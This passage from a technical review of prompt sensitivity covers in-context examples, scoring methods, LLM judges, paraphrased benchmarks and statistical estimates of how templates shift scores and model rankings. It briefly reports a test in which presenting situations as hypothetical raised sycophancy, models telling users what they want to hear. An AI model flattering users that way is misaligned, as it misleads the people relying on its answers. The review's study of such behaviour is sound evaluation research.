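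The two studies also agree about GPT-3. It was the largest model Min and colleagues tested, and Wei and colleagues found that it does not adopt the reversed rule. Examples can thus show a model the format and the permitted answers, and can also teach a new rule to a model capable of learning it from a prompt.

### Labels in later work

Both studies used models that are several generations old, and the claim that only large models follow flipped labels has not held up well. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced this behaviour in a single family of models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that copy information between positions, match the query's class to the examples and copy the matching label. Other components suppress the influence of the label's ordinary meaning, and they have a greater effect in models that follow flipped labels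 more strongly.

Results for small models still conflict. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped tasks, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concluded that small models cannot flip their labels. Part of the disagreement may come from the first study's measure, which counted any gain over the zero-shot score as learning. A model can make such a gain while still giving mostly the usual answers.

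The finding that examples convey format has held up better. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of example sound clips given to two models that accept audio, and the models kept to the required answer format just as often. Examples still need labels, though. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, examples without labels gave worse results than no examples. Examples with abstract labels gave better results than no examples, and those with meaningful labels did better still.

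Min and colleagues tested only tasks with listed options. Wrong labels can hurt performance much more when the model has to write the answer. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, random answers in the examples lowered Llama 2's scores by 27 to 29 points on two datasets of questions about passages, but never by more than 2.3 points on classification. The random answers came from other questions, so the examples suggested that an answer need not relate to its passage.

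### Adding more examples

If examples mainly show the format, one or two might be enough, and models that already produce the format without examples might not benefit from them. Dwivedi and Soni tested this on five instruction-tuned models, using their news-sorting prompt and 200 articles. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 by number of examples.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
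| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

A single example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 34 points, which fits the idea that the model could already sort the articles but didn't give its answers in a usable form. Examples made no statistically significant difference to the scores of the first two models and lowered those of the last two.

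Something other than the number of examples may have caused these drops. Each number of examples had one fixed set, grouped by category, so adding examples also changed which ones the model saw and which category came last. With fewer than four examples, at least one of the four categories was missing. Eight short news articles are far below Llama 3.1 8B's context limit, although Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight examples overwhelmed the model's context capacity.

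The parser had an even larger effect on some scores. With Dwivedi and Soni's first parser, Llama 3.3 70B scored 25.6 with five examples, because the parser found no label in 76% of the answers. With their second parser, it scored 78.5. They say the first parser missed labels inside longer sentences, but the code they print searches the whole answer and should have found them. Their sample answer also seems too long for their 20-token limit. The cause of the failures is therefore unclear, and the figures for this model should be treated with caution.

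### Interference from earlier examples

Examples of one task can also impair a model's performance on the next. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small Transformers to predict two kinds of function from examples:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = \frac{w_1x_1^2 + w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Each test prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and the model had to predict another value of the quadratic. Three quadratic examples alone brought the error almost to zero. The error was larger when linear examples came first, and it generally grew with the number of linear examples. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before.

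Networks trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, but they did worse when the order of the two tasks was reversed, probably because they had forgotten some of what they learned about linear functions. Networks that saw both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least.

No training prompt switched between functions, and a predictor that assumes one function per prompt should give weight to the early examples. Pretrained models may have learned to allow for changes of subject, and in the coin-flip experiment they did adapt when the coin's bias changed halfway. Rød and colleagues make no quantitative claims about large pretrained models, but they cite an experiment by Coleman and colleagues (2023) in which Vicuna-13B correctly answered every question about a short story when the prompt contained only that story, and about 75% when it contained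 eight stories.

### Examples and templates together

A template can supply some of the same information as examples. When Zhang and colleagues added instructions about answer format to their templates, examples helped less. On questions about a passage, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with the new template and no examples than with the old template and four examples. Correct labels also mattered less. With the old template, using random answers in the examples lowered GPT-4's score on one dataset from 73.2 to 63.6. With the new template, it scored 79.3 with correct answers and 79.8 with random ones.

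Examples can also change how much the choice of template matters. Ruis and colleagues tested whether models understand indirect replies, such as answering a party invitation with "I have to work" to mean no. Three of their templates put the exchange into an ordinary sentence, and three used fields such as "Question:" and "meaning:". Without examples, the base model Cohere-52B scored about 62% with the sentence templates and 54 to 56% with the field templates. Examples helped most with the templates on which it had done badly, and with 30 examples the standard deviation across templates fell from 4.0 points to 1.9.

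A smaller spread across templates is not always an improvement, because a model's scores can also be close together when it does badly with every template. This happened to the instruction-tuned model T0-11B with five examples. The standard deviation of its scores fell from 7.0 points to 0.2, while its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 47.0%, which is below chance.

For OPT-175B, another base model, examples raised accuracy with the sentence templates but not with the fields. An experimenter who used only one template could therefore have concluded that examples help OPT on this task or that they don't, depending on the template.

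## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the test set-up

Rewording a prompt changes a model's probabilities, and Liu and Chu trace the change to the model's hidden states. The effect on the score depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. If a model gives the right answer under every template but words it differently, a scorer that accepts only one wording will make the model look unstable. Two groups of researchers argue that much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity comes from mismatches like this, or from prompts that don't state the task.

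### Scoring that misses right answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models: four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Each model answered the questions in six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, most of them paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The study scored the models in two ways.

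The first way of scoring used fixed rules: label-probability scoring for three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap with a reference answer for questions about stories (NarrativeQA), and a parser for mathematics problems (MATH). In the second, the tested model wrote its answer freely, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, judged whether the two answers matched.

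The largest difference was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. With label-probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% (chance) to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. For each pair of templates they computed the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one order lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

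| Benchmark | Models ranked | Fixed rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the parser there already recognises equivalent expressions. A well-built rule-based parser can therefore be as stable as a judge. On GPQA, the models' ranking changed a lot between templates even with the judge.

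The templates suggest why label-probability scoring did so badly. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for the answer in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction puts most of its next-token probability on "I", so a scorer that looks for a letter at that position compares only the small probabilities that are left. Four other templates label the options with numbers instead of letters.

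The comparison changes both the scoring method and the output being scored, because the judge evaluates written answers while the fixed rules for multiple choice use probabilities. A lenient parser applied to the same written answers might have done as well as the judge. But having the model write out its answers does not by itself eliminate the sensitivity. In the experiment by Sclar and colleagues where removing colons changed accuracy so much, the two formats still differed by 28 points when the model generated its answers.

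Two older models gave similar results, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect newer models being more stable. The standard deviation for Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 14.1 points with fixed rules to 1.8 with the judge, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. At least for this model, much of the apparent instability came from the fixed rules missing correct answers.

Three students also checked 600 answers per benchmark, 12 for each of 50 questions, and mostly agreed with the judge. All 12 answers received the same verdict on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But the verdict changed at least once on the other 27%, and on 48% of GPQA questions. These figures are compatible with stable averages. If each answer independently had a 2.6% chance of departing from the usual verdict, 27% of questions would have at least one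 departure in 12 answers.

### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute the measured sensitivity more to the prompts than to the scoring. Many studies of sensitivity use very short templates in the style of the original GPT-3 experiments. One such template adds "All in all, the film was" after a review, and the test compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Neither word finishes the sentence naturally, whereas a word like "dull" would.

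Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts like this with ten that state the task and list the permitted labels. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on three text classification datasets and four multiple-choice ones. On multiple choice, accuracy varied by 2 to 3% across the prompts with full instructions and by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with instructions, so the instructions mainly made accuracy more stable.

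Part of that benefit may come from how the prompts end. All ten multiple-choice prompts with instructions end in "Answer:", but only two of the ten minimal ones do. The others stop after the options or end with phrases such as "Everything points to". Label-probability scoring depends on the model's probabilities for the next token, so ten prompts with the same ending would probably give more similar scores whatever came before it. Adding the instructions to prompts with each of the different endings would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the ending.

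Full instructions sometimes gave worse results. On AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics, they lowered accuracy for every model. With Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B, they also gave worse results on the other two text classification datasets, in some cases with more variation between prompts. This happened mostly with base models, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models perform poorly with longer instructions.

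With generation scoring, the instructions had a clearer advantage. Minimal prompts often scored below chance because the models continued the text without naming a label.

Two examples per class gave the largest and most consistent improvement in both accuracy and stability. Calibration with an empty input helped almost as much. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did 1.5% better than examples on film reviews and 8% worse on AG News. Using both added little, which suggests they correct the same problem. Instruction-tuned versions of the models were also more accurate, by about 1 to 15% with minimal prompts and 6 to 21% with instructions.

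After minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the labels probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. Pecher and colleagues argue that choices between such small numbers are more or less random. Low probabilities alone don't show that a choice is random, since a label with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is still ten times as probable as one with 10⁻¹⁰, and Llama 3.2 3B classified film reviews well with low label probabilities. Still, prompts that gave the labels more probability tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B.

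Some of the variation between minimal prompts is a response to ambiguity rather than prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. A prompt ending "the film was" doesn't pose a definite task, so a reader might reasonably guess different tasks for different prompts of this kind. A description of the task is meant to remove this ambiguity.

### Signs of the answer inside the network

If minimal prompts affected only the output, the right label should be equally easy to predict from the model's internal activations under both kinds of prompt. To test this, Pecher and colleagues trained a separate classifier, or probe, for each prompt and each layer to predict the right label from that layer's activations.

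On film reviews and AG News, the probes did about equally well with minimal prompts and full instructions. On a harder dataset with seven emotions, they did better with full instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, the probes were on average 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, and their accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt.

The type of label may explain the difference. A review's sentiment is a property of its text, so a probe can find it whatever the prompt. In a multiple-choice question the label is a letter, which a probe should find only if the model has started to work out the answer. If so, minimal prompts made the models worse at answering the questions, and a better scorer could not recover all of the lost accuracy. On AG News, by contrast, the instructions lowered accuracy but barely affected the probes, so that problem probably arose when the model turned its activations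 into an output.

### Judges that depend on their own instructions

A judge is also a language model with a prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how much 25 judges depend on the wording of their instructions. One version of an instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct", and another asks whether it is "accurate", with both requiring a yes or no.

Judges can also disagree with themselves when they see the same prompt twice, so each judge received each version twice. The cost of rewording is the difference

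$$\text{agreement between two runs of one wording} - \text{agreement between two wordings}$$

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The table gives the average drop for all judges that agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time.

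| Judge's task | Possible answers | Agreement lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. They grouped the judges by company when estimating uncertainty, because models from one company tend to behave alike. Only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were then clearly above 2 points. Merging the five-point ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the loss for coherence to 7.4 points, so about 59% of the original loss came from the five-point scale.

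These results limit what an evaluator can conclude from a judge's scores, but they don't overturn Hua and colleagues' findings. Their judge received essentially the same instructions whichever template the tested model had seen, so sensitivity to those instructions could not make one template look better than another. The judge also compared responses with the correct answer, which is easier than deciding whether a statement is true. The greater risk is that two laboratories with differently worded judge prompts would report different scores for the same model. The difference could still be small, because verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

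*JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models among its judges, and neither people nor other models independently checked that its paired instructions call for the same judgement.

The study also found that a noisy set-up can hide sensitivity. When the researchers ran Haiku, the judge, inside an agent program that gave it 50 items at a time, its coherence ratings became much less reliable, with its self-agreement falling from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured loss from rewording also fell, from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

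### Changing the question instead of the template

Some studies still find accuracy drops of several points in recent models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked each model for the letter of its answer. The table gives the drop in accuracy (%) for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. "Padding" means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and "added text" includes personas and emotional phrases.

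| Model | Typos and spacing in words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered scores most consistently. They make the question itself harder to read, whereas Hua and colleagues changed only the text around the questions, so the two results are compatible. Padding is closer to a change of template. It hardly affected the two commercial models but did affect the smaller open ones, although part of their loss could again come from the scoring if padding led them to answer in an unexpected form.

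Romanou and colleagues also report that a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, and that such changes account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. They ran each prompt only once, so that share includes any random variation between runs, and they call it an upper bound.

Rewording a question can also change what it asks. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the MMLU benchmark and tested 23 models on the rewritten version. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.6. But in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", so a student who knew the theory might hesitate too. Some of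 the 7.7-point drop probably reflects lost information.

AMEGA is a set of clinical questions with free-form answers, which a judge scores out of 50. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by at most 2.5 points for every model except the smallest. This fits Hua and colleagues' argument about scoring, but the drop may also be small because free-form questions have no answer options whose technical terms a synonym could distort.

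*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) is a weaker reply. It tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, on 100 medical questions. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original wording to 93–95% when the sentences were restructured. The paper defines this share separately from clinical correctness but later calls it accuracy, so the drop may largely concern the form of the answers. One of its synonym examples also changes the meaning, replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

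Rewording may matter more in tests of how a model behaves than in tests of what it knows, because behaviour often has no single right answer. A test in mid-2026 gave 14 models prompts from evaluations of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reworded in 26 ways. The effects were inconsistent across models and evaluations, except that presenting a situation as hypothetical raised sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though a few Llama models accounted for much of that trend. The test used only two or three original prompts per evaluation, too few to support general conclusions. A hypothetical question also arguably differs from a real one, so the rise in sycophancy may not be due to wording alone.

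### Whether size, tuning and examples help

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models using a measure that doesn't depend on a parser or a judge. It starts from the joint effects of groups of words on the log-odds of the right answer. If one group has the effect *I* under one template and *I*′ under another, its relative change is

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

This value is 0 when the effect stays the same and 2 when its sign reverses. It was about 0.03 for the words "lay" and "eggs" in the question about animals. The model's score is the average of this value over all the important word groups, template pairs and questions.

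Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Even the lowest score is high, equivalent to every important effect changing by a factor of about 4.5. Models with lower scores tended to give the same answer under different templates more often.

Almost all the instruction-tuned models had lower sensitivity scores than their base versions, and within a model series, larger models had lower scores than smaller ones. Adding examples to the prompt also lowered the score, and the first example accounted for most of the reduction. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models, even when both used a similar number of weights per token. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the template may send the same question through different parts of such a model.

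All of these factors mainly affected the joint effects of small groups of words. The effects of large groups remained unstable, which fits earlier findings that model size, tuning and examples do not remove sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues, for example, found large differences between prompt formats regardless of model size. The measure also picks up changes inside the model that don't change the answer, so we can't use it to tell how much a benchmark score would vary.

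Evidence from scores is more mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models lost less to typos, but only by about 2 points, and Qwen3 8B lost more to padding than Qwen3 4B. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size among three Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Kostić and colleagues found none either, but they measured the drop in points, which favours weak models. Llama 3.2 1B lost only 0.9 points to synonyms on MMLU, but its original score of 25.7% could hardly fall further because guessing alone would give about 25%.

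The case for examples is stronger, because Pecher and colleagues found the same benefit in accuracy that Qin and colleagues found in joint effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) also cites evidence that models given hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to their order.

### Reasoning models

Models that reason before answering may depend less on the template, because the answer no longer has to come straight after it. In the best direct test, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The first prompt just asked for the answer. The second described the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method for working through the options. The third required the reply to be only a letter. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

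| Model | Simple question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

None of the eight models' overall scores differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any differences were smaller than 2 points, but both models scored close to 100%, which left little room for variation. The two small models' scores had plenty of room to vary, yet they differed by at most 1.5 points. However, the uncertainty for these two models was too large to rule out a true difference of more than 2 points.

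On a separate exam with only 77 questions, the distilled Llama model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the same three prompts, a statistically significant difference that disappeared on the larger set. At an accuracy near 60%, each score on the smaller exam has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and testing eight models makes at least one misleading result more likely.

GPT-5 appears stable here but much less so in *Brittlebench*, where paraphrasing lowered its performance by 5.7%. *Brittlebench* ran the model with minimal reasoning, which may explain part of the gap, but it also reworded the questions themselves and used different benchmarks. Running the same altered questions with full and minimal reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributes.

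Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and Ku's three prompts all made the task clear. Reasoning is less likely to help when the wording leaves the task open to interpretation. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5, replacing a formal statement of uncertainty with "give or take" led the model to rely far too heavily on the description, even in replies that contained reasoning.

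## What a score from one prompt says about a model's capability

Benchmark results often come from a single prompt, but people read them as facts about the model alone. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of science questions correctly with one template. That figure depends on both the model and the template. A reader may want to know the model's average accuracy over all the templates a sensible evaluator could have written, or its highest possible accuracy with any prompt, but one run doesn't directly measure either.

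A model's score with one prompt is a lower bound on the highest accuracy it can reach with any prompt. If the model scores well above chance with one template, then at least one prompt draws out the ability. A low score is evidence only against the prompt that the evaluator tried, and another prompt might work much better. In an experiment by Sclar and colleagues, removing colons from the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. An evaluator who had tried only the format with colons might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

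### How far one template can mislead

If a model's true accuracy with a template is 70%, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145$$

or about 1.4 points. This is how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew 1,000 other questions and kept the template. Now suppose that accuracy also varies between templates, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances of independent errors add up, so the typical error of one template's score, as an estimate of the average over templates, is

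$$\sqrt{1.45^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}$$

More questions would hardly help. Even with 10,000, the error would be 5.0 points. Running ten templates on the same 1,000 questions reduces it to

$$\sqrt{1.45^2 + \frac{5^2}{10}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

This calculation assumes that the evaluator draws the templates independently and at random from the plausible ones, and that a template's effect doesn't depend on which questions are in the test. It also assumes that the error from the choice of questions is the same for all ten templates, so averaging doesn't reduce it. This last assumption is pessimistic, because if that error were independent for each template, the overall error would be 5.2/√10, or 1.6 points. Treating the templates as independent is optimistic, because ten rewordings of one original resemble each other. If their effects have a correlation of 0.3, the overall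 error rises to 3.4 points.

Testing each question with ten templates takes ten times as many runs as testing it with one, but an evaluator who wants only the average over templates doesn't need the extra runs. By drawing a separate template for each question at random from a large pool, the evaluator can estimate that average from 1,000 runs with an error of about 1.4 points. This method can't measure how any particular template performs.

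The standard deviation of 5 points is only an illustration. In one test by Hua and colleagues, where a judge scored the answers, it was 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the total error with one template is 1.8 points, mostly from the questions. So one prompt can be enough to estimate the average if it states the task clearly and the scoring identifies right answers. The evaluator still needs to try a few other templates to check whether the variation is that small.

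Comparing two models on the same template can be unreliable, because a template that suits one model often doesn't suit another. If the template's effects on the two models are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, so two equally capable models could easily score 7 points apart.

### Rankings that depend on the paraphrase

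*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much model rankings change when only the wording of the instruction changes. The researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand and kept about 200 paraphrases per task. For another 14 tasks, they used 7 to 12 paraphrases that other researchers had written. The main test covered 16 open instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, and a smaller test added four OpenAI models. They collected about 6.5 million answers, using at most 100 questions per template.

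Kendall's W measures how much the templates agree on the ranking of the models. It is 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry (simple word tasks) | 10 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

On 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, at least one pair of templates produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another. These pairs are the most discordant among thousands, so they don't show how much a ranking usually changes. Sampling error also changes rankings, since two equally good models often score 5 or more points apart on 100 questions. But it can't explain all of the variation, because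 performance differed significantly between templates on 21 of the 25 tasks. Strict scoring may explain part of the rest, because answers on the BIG-bench tasks had to match the reference exactly.

The same edit to a prompt can help one model and hurt another in the same family. When the task was to write a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. The accuracies on this task are all multiples of 1/26, presumably because there is one question per letter. Each therefore has a standard error of up to 10 points, but changes this large are still unlikely to be due to chance.

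A benchmark's own instruction is also unrepresentative of the plausible ones. For the four OpenAI models on LMentry, the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the base model davinci, they added 21 points on average. The benchmark's creators may have kept instructions that worked well, or the instructions may have appeared in the models' training data. Either way, the official score overstates what a user with a different wording should expect.

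### Different measures for different users

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on who needs the result:

| User | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone building one application with a fixed prompt | Score of the best template |
| A developer reporting results for a new language model | Average over templates |
| Someone choosing a model for a platform with many tasks or user-visible prompts | Combined score |

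The combined score rewards a high best score and penalises a large drop from the best to the average:

$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \left[1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\right]$$

On a task of finding rhymes, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place with a best score of 0.74. Its average across prompts was only 0.17, which reduces its combined score to 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A hypothetical model with a best score of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would get a higher combined score, 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.48. Falcon would still be the better choice for a developer who can search for its best prompt and keep using it, but the hypothetical model would suit a chatbot whose users write their own prompts.

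### Estimating the whole distribution from few runs

Testing 100 templates on every question of a large benchmark is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, therefore developed PromptEval, which estimates the distribution of scores over a given set of templates from a small share of the runs. It borrows a model from educational testing, where each student has an ability and each exam question a difficulty. Here templates take the place of students:

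$$P(\text{template } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The number $\theta_i$ describes how well template $i$ works, and $\beta_j$ describes how hard question $j$ is. With a template at θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance for one with β = 2. With a template at θ = 0, the chances are 50% and 12%.

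PromptEval runs a sample of template-question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often. It then fits the θs and βs to the results by logistic regression. It estimates each template's score by combining the observed answers with the predicted chances of a correct answer on the remaining questions. Better versions also predict θ from features of the template's text, such as line breaks and colons, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

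PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as many runs as two ordinary evaluations of the MMLU benchmark. On single tasks, 200 runs were enough to estimate the median, but the extremes needed more. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get.

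They also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Within a subject, the best and worst templates differed by about 10 points for most models. The highest and lowest of 100 values from a normal distribution are about five standard deviations apart, so a 10-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points, part of which is sampling error. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the gaps were smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. A ranking can therefore hold across templates when the benchmark is large and the models differ enough.

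NIST, the US standards institute, used a related family of statistical models in its report AI 800-3 to quantify the uncertainty of benchmark scores, with data from 22 frontier models.

A weakness of PromptEval's formula is that it gives each template a single number, which implies that a template that is better on one question is better on all of them. The proof that the estimates approach the true distribution assumes this is correct.

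### Equal averages with different answers

Two templates that each get 70 of 100 questions right may get the same 70 right. Or each may get 10 right that the other gets wrong, so that 20 answers depend on the template although the averages are equal. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures how much a comparison of averages hides. For each question it takes the gap between the best and worst result over the templates, and averages these gaps over the questions (the local span). The global span is the gap between the best and worst template's average score. The interaction fraction is

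$$1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

In the example with 20 changed answers, the local span is 0.20 and the global span is 0, so the fraction is 1. If one template had instead correctly answered every question the other did, plus 20 more, both spans would be 0.20 and the fraction would be 0.

Sadrieh concludes that the interaction between phrasing and question accounts for 54% of the variability per question, on average, over 11 datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing only the best and worst templates' averages would miss that part. This share was above 70% on two datasets, ANLI and WiC, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

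The 54% is one minus a ratio of two gaps, not a share of variance, and it comes from small models that Sadrieh had fine-tuned. It fell from 66% in the smaller Qwen3 model to 41% in the larger one, and from 57% to 53% between the smaller and larger Llama models. It may be lower still in current large models. Still, the 54% means that PromptEval's formula is only approximate for small fine-tuned models like these. That probably matters more for predictions about single questions than for a template's average, where errors can cancel out.

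Average accuracy and stability can also change separately. When Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction, their average scores rose, but the variation per question didn't reliably fall. A different training method nearly halved that variation in the two smallest models with little loss of accuracy. Different phrasings often produce opposite updates to the same weight during training, and this method follows only the dominant direction.

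A question that the model gets wrong with every template shows no variation, so a weak model can look stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variation for "solvable" questions alone, those the model gets right with at least one template. This filter is reasonable, but it is a poor test of ability because, with three options and 15 templates, a model that guessed at random each time would get 99.8% of questions right at least once.

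### Searching for the best prompt

Nobody can try every prompt, so we usually don't know the highest accuracy a model could reach. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Good prompts may still be easy to find in practice, but a search can't normally show that it has found the best one.

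Luck also inflates the best score in a search, as with the 96 equally good prompts considered earlier, even when some templates really are better. Suppose 100 templates have true accuracies that average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each is tested on a different set of 100 questions. Each score then has a sampling error of 4.6 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of 6.8. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at about 87%. Only 25/(25 + 21), or 54%, of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between templates, so the winner would average only about 79% on new questions. With 1,000 questions per template, the winner would score about 83% in the search and average about 82% on new questions.

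Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions. Choosing a long prompt takes more questions, because there are more ways for it to fit the particular questions used. Yu and colleagues prove that the number required grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

Sampling error inflates reported ranges in the same way. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond ranged from 20% to 50% across prompt variations, but it used only 50 questions and up to 25 variations. If the true accuracy were 35% with every variation, and the errors were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest of 25 scores would still average about 26 points. Testing every variation on the same questions would make that gap smaller, but the reported range is still weak evidence that changing the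 prompt has a large effect.

### Choosing a template without labels

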